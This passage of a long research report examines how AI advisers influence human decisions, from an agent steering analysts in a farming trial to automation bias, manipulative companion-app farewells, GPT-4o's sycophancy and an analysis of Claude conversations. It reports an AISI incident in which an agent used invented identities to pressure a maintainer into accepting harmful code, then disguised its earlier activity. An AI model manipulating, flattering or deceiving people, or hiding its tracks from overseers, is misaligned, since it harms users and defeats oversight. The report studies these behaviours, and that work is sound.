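The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the difference at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's final lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The final lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this result was less certain still (p = 0.110).

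Yet the leanings in the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations on whether to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Both results can be true because the analysts' earlier choices largely determined their estimates, and the estimates largely determined their recommendations. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. For most analysts, the estimate had already settled the recommendation by the time they reached the final question.

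As a simplified example, suppose the estimate starts at 3.5%, right on the threshold, and each of the four choices is equally likely to add or subtract one point. In ten of the 16 possible combinations, the estimate ends up at least 2 points above or below the threshold, which settles the recommendation. In the other six, the changes cancel out, and only then can the final lean make a difference. If it sways half the analysts in those six cases, its effect across all 16 is about 19 percentage points. Someone who knew only the first four leans could predict all ten settled cases and half of the others, or 81% in total. These figures are close to the real ones partly by luck, since the example assumes that analysts always follow the first four leans.

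The 82% deserves less weight than the 72-point effect. It comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers hadn't committed to in advance, and from fewer than 50 people, since some analysts recommended a compromise such as another trial year. Whatever the exact figure, an organisation that leaves the technical choices to an AI agent and reserves the final decision for a person may have handed most of that decision to the agent.

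### The analysts' own accounts

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without letting them look back at the conversation. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright reports that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

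Analysts who had followed all four leans were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had departed from at least one. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it), the first group's confidence averaged 71 and the second group's averaged 73.

Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, called this classic subconscious manipulation, according to 新智元, but the answers don't prove it. The analysts were asked why they had chosen the option, not where they had got the idea, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give that argument as their reason. The 15% is the share who volunteered that the agent had played a part, so more may have known it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

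KIberblick points out that organisations treat a signature under a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement. A supervisor who asked these analysts to justify their choices would have heard sound reasons, given with normal confidence, but the analysts would seldom have mentioned the agent.

Before AI, experts also denied outside influences on their decisions. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the altered prices shifted their valuations as much as the students'. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*, in which the first figure someone is given draws their own estimate toward it. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had based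 their valuations on the property and the neighbourhood.

### Limits of the trial

The analysts had all passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what, but they were new to farming. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on whether to measure yield by land or by cost. The data were artificial, no real farm would be affected, and both options were always defensible, so an analyst risked little by agreeing. The advisers in the hidden-objective experiment by Sabour and colleagues promoted options designed to be bad, which is a harder test of resistance.

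According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. This is only weak evidence that experience makes no difference. Just under a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less, so comparing them with the rest means comparing about 16 people with 34, which could miss a sizeable difference.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then picking the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to depend on small choices of method, but matters more for borderline results such as the 17-point one.

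The researchers also instructed the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might argue less persistently, but it would still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Outside the experiment, a coin flip wouldn't decide which options the agent favored, so the same model would tend to push different analysts in the same direction.

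Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Six of them (55%) made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6%). The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Because they had chosen not to use AI, they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, banning the agent to protect analysts' independence might also make their statistics worse.

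### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because no alarm went off. People also rely on automated advice too little. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject useful advice, and on alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding to warnings because they get so many.

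Researchers usually study automation bias by comparing a person's decision with a correct answer. The farming trial had no correct answer, so this method could not show whether anyone relied on the agent too much. Medicine allows clearer tests because researchers can deliberately show doctors wrong advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell much less among the most experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

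Computer aids don't always harm skilled people least. The Transmitter cites an older study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used one.

AI training doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors with AI training a language model's advice on a set of cases. Those whose advice included deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

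Doctors can also give an AI too little weight. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) describes an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners. An AI diagnosis changed their estimates of a patient's risk of a urinary infection less than an equally informative rapid test did. The doctors already knew and trusted rapid tests. A diagnosis alone also gives a doctor less information than an AI agent that argues for its conclusion and answers questions.

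Expertise seems to help most when there is an error to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent to work on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output, even if this meant not finishing.

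The same experts could have checked every line of the farming analysis and found nothing wrong with an agent's preference for yield per hectare. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will miss steering done by choosing one sound option over another.

### Risk scores in court

Judges in parts of the United States receive statistical scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. Researchers can therefore study algorithmic advice in decisions that affect real people's freedom.

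In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined felony sentencing in Virginia. After the state introduced risk scores, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. Reoffending didn't clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They also remained lenient toward young defendants, whom the scores rated as high-risk, probably because they considered young people less to blame.

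*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to release arrested people before trial saw risk scores in some cases but not in others. In the early data, the scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions, but there were hints that they made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

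An overall effect near zero can hide influence on individual cases. If scores lengthen half of all sentences by a tenth and shorten the other half by the same amount, the average stays the same even though every defendant's sentence has changed. The Virginia results partly follow this pattern.

The court trial in Dane County also compared decisions made with and without advice, whereas Anthropic's farming trial compared the effects of advice for one option with those of advice for the other. Suppose a judge switches in 60% of the cases where an adviser disagrees, as the analysts did after taking a side. If the adviser agrees with the judge's first view 90% of the time, showing its advice would change only 6% of decisions. If a coin flip determines the advice, it would disagree with the judge half the time and change 30% of decisions. A risk score that mostly confirms what a judge already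 thinks can therefore have little effect, even if the judge would be easy to mislead.

This difference in measurement may explain much of the gap, but the situations differ too. A risk score is a number from a fixed formula, with no argument attached and no target. Judges also hear from prosecutors and defence lawyers, who argue for opposite outcomes, while the analysts heard only from the agent. A judge may know things about the defendant that the formula leaves out, such as a new job or a threat to a witness, but the analysts had no private knowledge of the farms. A judge who releases someone who then commits a murder may also have to answer for it in public, whereas the analysts' client was fictional. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so neither can separate these explanations.

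The court results therefore show how judges respond to a simple score that nobody designed to steer them, so they don't set an upper limit on what a better adviser could do. Judges' leniency toward young defendants is a regular departure from the advice, the kind that Xu and Dean's algorithm learns and corrects for, but the court tools made no such corrections.

### When advice becomes routine

The farming trial lasted about an hour per person, but officials may use the same system for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool repeatedly.

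They divide the effect of a tool into parts. The *immediate effect* is the change in outcomes when someone uses the tool for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the further change that comes from having used it on every earlier decision. Together they make up the *global effect*, the difference between always having the tool and never having it:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

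For example, suppose a new hospital alarm catches ten extra infections per thousand patients, but only three once doctors have started ignoring it after many false alarms. The immediate effect is 10, the habituation effect is −7 and the global effect is 3. Habituation can also work the other way, if people check an adviser carefully at first and then stop. A *skilling effect* is the difference in performance between people who lose a tool they are used to and people who never had it. A negative value would mean that the first group's own skills had faded.

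Repeated use also complicates the court trial. A judge who sees scores in some cases may learn from them to worry more about missed court dates, even in cases without scores. The two sets of decisions will then be more alike, and the comparison will understate the scores' influence. Imai and colleagues tested for this effect and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

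Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning decision-makers to always have the tool, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with long-term users on the same date isolates the effect of getting used to the tool, and comparing people who have just stopped with those who never started isolates any change in skill.

### Civil servants and national security

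Experiments with civil servants have had mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands follow a prediction more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no such tendency in an experiment with 1,345 civil servants or in two earlier experiments with other participants.

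In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This didn't happen among the civil servants, who took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them more careful. If so, the result reflects the timing of the experiment as well as their profession.

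Officials can be easy to steer even if they trust algorithms no more than human experts. If they follow both advisers 80% of the time, an experiment comparing the two will detect no automation bias, but either adviser will have a great deal of influence over their decisions.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults from nine countries to identify aircraft in a national-security task, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the participants' confidence also affected how much they relied on advice.

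If officers respond similarly, a short introductory course on AI could turn mild sceptics into people who trust it too readily. But the participants were members of the public at a screen. Military staff have training, procedures and superiors to consult, and may have only minutes to decide, with lives at risk. These conditions could make excessive trust more or less likely, because procedures can require a second check but time pressure discourages one.

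### Safeguards for professional judgement

One precaution against bad advice is to decide before hearing it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who weren't professionals, on a task about healthier meals. Some had to decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These measures, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. However, participants liked them less, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

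The farming trial gives a rough idea of how far an early commitment might protect an expert. Analysts who had taken a side kept to it 94% of the time when the agent agreed and 40% of the time when it disagreed, a gap of about 54 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. Commitment may have helped, but these analysts had chosen to speak first and may have had stronger views. Even so, most of those the agent contradicted gave way, and the analyst with the 40-minute plan had followed this safeguard exactly. A written first opinion does let a supervisor see which choices changed and ask why.

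A second adviser could supply arguments that the first leaves out. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that their agent seldom explained why a competent expert might prefer the other option. They suggest that agents should make the best case for each side or ask for the user's view first, but they didn't test either idea. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested opposing advisers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. However, those questions had correct answers, and a false claim is easier for an opponent to attack than a reasonable preference. When an expert must choose whether to prioritize yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost,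 a debate can make the expert aware of the choice but can't settle it.

For an analysis like the farming one, a person can also look at the result of every combination of options. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusion would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions, which an AI agent could run in minutes. If 15 of them put the benefit above the board's threshold, the leans hardly matter. If eight do, the board should know that the data haven't settled the question. This protects only against leans on choices that someone has identified, so an agent that also decides which choices to list still has some control over the conclusion.

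Organisations can measure deference by copying the trial's method. With the staff's prior agreement, they could randomise which option an agent favours in a sample of decisions where either option is acceptable, then calculate how often staff follow it. If the agent had no influence, the follow rate across n separate decisions would average 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 5 percentage points for 100 decisions. A follow rate above 60% would be hard to attribute to chance. A gentler method is to record the agent's recommendation in every case but hide it in some, chosen at random. If staff match the recommendation 90% of the time when they see it and 70% when they don't, it is changing at least a fifth of their decisions.

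Both checks measure how much staff defer to the adviser in ordinary cases, but an adviser like Scriven's secretive predictor would wait for a more important case to use its influence. Low deference in the sample would protect against this better than good behavior by the adviser, because it reflects how the staff make decisions.

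## Records of AI systems in everyday use

An organisation that hides an AI's recommendation from its staff in randomly chosen cases can measure how much the recommendation changes their decisions. Companies that run public chatbots seldom have such a comparison, although they store millions of conversations from everyday use. These records can show what a system did and how often, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it changed anyone's decisions.

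The records also tend not to show why a system influenced its users. The company may have designed the product to do so, the system may have learned to do so in training without anyone intending it, or users may have asked it to make their decisions. A company can remove a feature it designed, but it may not notice a behavior its model learned in training, and it has little control over how many people want to be told what to do.

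### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the apps respond when a user tries to leave.

People quite often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. They did so in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye. An app can therefore detect that someone has decided to leave and respond before they go.

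The researchers recorded how six apps replied when a user said goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each app. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the chatbot would suffer, or hinted at a reward for staying.

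| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish average 37.4%. The replies came from real products, but no human user received them, so the audit can't show whether they would keep anyone from leaving.

To measure that, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then sent a goodbye message. A control group got a polite farewell, and the others got one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

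After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective manipulative reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. People spent some of the extra time repeating that they were leaving, which happened in about three-quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers read that had continued after a manipulative reply. Many people stayed polite, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

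The promise of one more thing worked by making people curious. Those who received it didn't expect to enjoy the conversation any more than the control group did. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise was as effective after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship.

A further 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Pleading and pretending to restrain the user made them more inclined to stop using the app, but the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, did not. A company that tracked only how long people stayed and how many quit would see that this tactic lengthened stays without increasing the number who quit.

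This evidence does not show that the companies designed the behaviour. They have a financial motive, and Flourish's record shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from developers' instructions to the chatbots or from training. Users may also be responsible for some of the tactics. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, and some may cling to users because their creators wanted them to be jealous.

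### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it added that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

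OpenAI made the model sycophantic unintentionally. The training favoured replies that people approved of, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, and as a by-product the model tended to encourage anger and impulsive plans.

The update also passed OpenAI's checks, with good results in its standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. It has since promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

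An A/B test is one of the few real comparisons companies make in everyday use. In this test, OpenAI measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use. It has not reported whether people who got the new version quarrelled more or made more rash decisions than people who kept the old one.

Evidence on sycophancy in newer models is limited. Anthropic said in 2026 that sycophancy had declined across generations of its models but hadn't disappeared, and gave no figures. The ChatGPT-5.5 advisers in the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues usually endorsed what the person was doing, though agreeing with someone about a charitable gift isn't necessarily sycophantic.

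### Asking to be told

Anthropic made its statement about sycophancy when it announced *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations with what they call *disempowerment potential*, which they divide into three categories:

- *Reality distortion*: the AI confirms a doubtful belief or supplies a false one, for example by agreeing that the government is plotting against the user.
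- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner's behaviour is "toxic".
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over a decision that depends on their values, or gets the AI to script it, as with a message that ends a relationship.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

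| Category | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even at this low rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion.

Moderate action distortion is probably more important than severe action distortion for consequential decisions. In a severe case, someone hands over many decisions in different parts of their life. Conversations with moderate distortion are about 50 times as common, and they can involve a few isolated but significant decisions.

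Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

In most of these conversations, users asked questions like "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepted the answer with little resistance. In the reality-distortion cases, the AI mostly agreed with what the user already believed and seldom made things up. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it. Claude's training still affected how easily users could choose to depend on it. A differently trained model might have asked a user what they wanted to tell their partner before writing the message.

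Disempowerment potential was more common among people who were in distress, attached to the AI, reliant on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect that people in a crisis have more personal decisions to ask about. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, a user had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

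The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they think these figures are probably too low. But when cases are this rare, even a few false alarms could make the figures too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

### Approval and regret

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

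Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. But users who seemed to have acted on a false belief still rated their conversations above average. Most of them expressed no regret and still held the belief. A company that used ratings to detect harm would therefore miss many of the people whose beliefs Claude had distorted.

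Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they can't show whether the user would have preferred a more independent-minded reply.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued for several months, so the release can't fully explain it. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems with an AI. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed, because people complain less as models make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of the total.

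### What the person would have decided

A log starts when someone opens the chat, and by then they may have made up their mind. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, it advises all of them to leave, and 60 do. The log would be the same whether 55 people would have left anyway, meaning the advice added five separations, or only 20 would have, meaning it added 40.

Comparing people who ask a chatbot about leaving with people who never asked doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced their decision, because those who ask are more likely to be unhappy already. The order of events doesn't show this either. Someone who writes "you're right, I'll do it" may have been persuaded, or may have kept asking until they got the answer they wanted.

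Chat logs often don't contain the user's decision. Someone who leaves their partner, for example, has no particular reason to tell the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* treats each conversation separately, so it could not have connected a breakup mentioned in a new chat a week later to the earlier conversation.

Regret is a poor substitute for the missing comparison, because people also regret decisions that were entirely their own. They can also be pleased with a decision that someone else steered them into. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most participants were pleased with the advisers that had hidden objectives.

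A company could learn more by giving some users, chosen at random, a version of its assistant that asks for their own view before advising them. A few weeks later, it could ask both groups what they had decided. Anthropic suggests interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials as future work. Deliberately giving some users a more sycophantic assistant would be much harder to justify, although OpenAI gave some users one by accident in an A/B test.

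The lack of comparisons also makes it hard to tell how much AI persuasion matters outside experiments. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) argues that AI systems probably don't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, and that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Researchers can't settle the question from chat logs, because a chatbot that changes people's minds can leave records very similar to those of one that agrees with people who have already decided.

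### An agent and a software maintainer

Influence is sometimes easier to trace when the person's job is to accept or refuse requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an AI agent that tried to influence such a gatekeeper in July 2026. The agent was taking part in a security test, not everyday use, but the person it approached was a member of the public.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 independent signs of the same tendency.

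In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. AISI found no evidence that the incident harmed anyone.

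The agent was aiming for a particular decision, gathered information about the people who could make it, and changed its approach when it met resistance. This is close to the predict-and-steer loop, although AISI had given the agent only a technical goal and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to treat the task as impossible to complete in the intended way. But agents sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions.

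AISI isn't sure to what extent the agent believed the situation was a fictional exercise. One refusal also doesn't show how often maintainers would give in to such an approach, or whether a human attacker would have done better. The maintainer was dealing with strangers and could inspect the code, which gave some protection that a minister with a trusted adviser might lack. Even so, AISI judged that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that human vigilance stopped them where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

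### Other gatekeepers

The AI Security Institute discussed the incident again in December 2026, in a review of its research on influence. The review also mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. In those cases the gatekeepers are recruiters, and people chose the target and the method. Measuring how much the AI contributed would require knowing how often similar applicants got jobs without it.

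*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for working together on tasks. They made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. Why they chose that name is unclear, and the account doesn't show that they persuaded the administrator, or anyone else, to do anything.

### Officials who use chatbots

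An AI system can steer a minister's decision only if the minister uses it, or relies on someone who does. There is much less evidence about such use than about the public's use of chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* notes that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use chatbots to help write speeches.

Help with a speech differs from policy advice, and a politician may have settled on a position before starting to write. The drafting could still change the politician's opinions, as writing suggestions did for people in the autocomplete experiments, but the speeches alone can't show whether this happens.

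The Claude conversations can't fill this gap. Anthropic reports that about 3% of those concerning law and government had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. But the method doesn't identify who is asking, and a legal question could come from a tenant in a dispute with a landlord as easily as from an official. The data also come only from the consumer service, so they may miss officials who use a system supplied by their department.

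A government could collect better evidence by having officials record a first decision before they consult a chatbot, and by hiding some of the chatbot's advice at random. But it would still have no record when an official asked a chatbot on a personal phone.

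## Ethical and legal arguments about steering

Doctors and lawyers change people's decisions every day, and often they should. So proof that a chatbot changed an official's decision, even with a complete record of what it told the official, wouldn't show that the influence was wrong. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when influence becomes manipulation, and a European Union ban uses some of the same ideas.

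### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential account, treats manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless".

Guilt trips and nagging are counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Most people would call them manipulative but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they are obvious. Radim Belohrad defends a version of this view in which only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, like that of Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting against him. This version covers many cases but not all, since a teenager who nags a parent for a phone doesn't hide wanting one.

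Robert Noggle has argued since 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Emotional blackmail seems to be a counterexample. If a man threatens to end a friendship unless his friend does what he wants, she may be right to believe him and to be upset. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. But someone who gives in to save a friendship may have chosen sensibly, so the reply may not cover every case.

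Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator, who in his account disregards whether a method gives the other person good reasons to do what the manipulator wants. He first called this carelessness, but a schemer who plans every word is not careless, so in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference. The schemer cares whether the method works, but not whether it reveals good reasons. Dressing up for a job interview is a harder case, because the candidate may not care whether a suit is a good reason to hire anyone, yet few people would object. A defender of Klenk's account could call this harmless manipulation, which is how the philosopher Shlomo Cohen treats many small social tactics.

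AI makes it more pressing to decide whether manipulation requires intention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's definition as one about an agent who intentionally influences someone. A program that tries thousands of page designs and keeps the ones that sell most may have no such intention, even if a person who chose the same designs would be a manipulator. Klenk's account fits this program more easily, because the program selects designs without regard to whether they give anyone a good reason to buy. Another option is to call the program manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent such influence.

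### Three advisers

The accounts give different answers about three AI advisers from earlier sections:

- Xu and Dean's lending system knows that a manager treats a reported 80% as 67%. It reports 94%, and the manager correctly approves the loan.
- The agent in Anthropic's farming trial argues honestly for one of two defensible options, but a coin toss has decided which.
- The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment argues for the worse of two funds, after investors have learned that it belongs to a bank with a stake in their choice.

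| Adviser | Is the influence hidden? | Does it work by inducing a mistake? | Is it indifferent to good reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending system | Yes | The manager believes a false figure but makes the right decision | Depends on why the designer inflated the figure |
| Agent with a coin-toss lean | The arguments are open but the coin toss isn't | Probably not | Yes in its choice of side, no in its choice of arguments |
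| Bank's chatbot | No | Yes | Yes |

Even similar philosophical accounts of manipulation give different answers about the lending system. On Noggle's 1996 test, the manager's false belief is enough to make the report manipulative. On Jason Hanna's, the report is not manipulative, because the influence must make a person's deliberation worse and the manager ends up giving the applicant's prospects their proper weight. On Klenk's, the answer depends on whether the designer is indifferent to good reasons. A designer who would inflate the figure for any target is indifferent, while one who wants the manager to respond properly to the applicant's real prospects is not.

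The farming agent is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that manipulation induces mistakes. The analysts heard true arguments and chose a method that a competent expert could defend, yet the coin shifted their choices by 72 percentage points. They may have paid too little attention to the other option, since the agent seldom argued for it, but no reviewer could point to an error.

A test based only on hidden influence seems too lenient. It would clear the bank's chatbot because of its disclosure, although the chatbot promotes a fund that no sensible investor would pick. A regulator might still prefer this test, because checking for a disclosure is much easier than finding out how a system chose its arguments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a law against the worst kinds.

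### Steering people for their own good

The lending system is about the most sympathetic case of a deceptive adviser, because its false figure helps the manager achieve their own goal of approving sound loans. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges on similar grounds, as a way for governments and employers to help people choose better without removing any options. Some defenders add that some influence is unavoidable, so a surgeon may as well mention survival and death rates in the order that helps the patient.

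The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify deliberate influence of the same kind. In its example, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

The argument from unavoidability is even weaker for the lending system, which had an honest figure to report. The system could have reported 80% and added that the manager has tended to underrate applicants with this score. A defender could object that 80% also misleads this manager, who will act as if the figure were 67%, but the lie was unnecessary if the added information is enough for the manager to decide well.

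Sunstein doesn't think good intentions are enough to justify steering people. He has argued that a manipulative nudge can sometimes be justified, and in 2025 he proposed a legal right against manipulation, including manipulation by AI. Critics of government nudging, such as Mark White, object that it is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people's choices for their own benefit.

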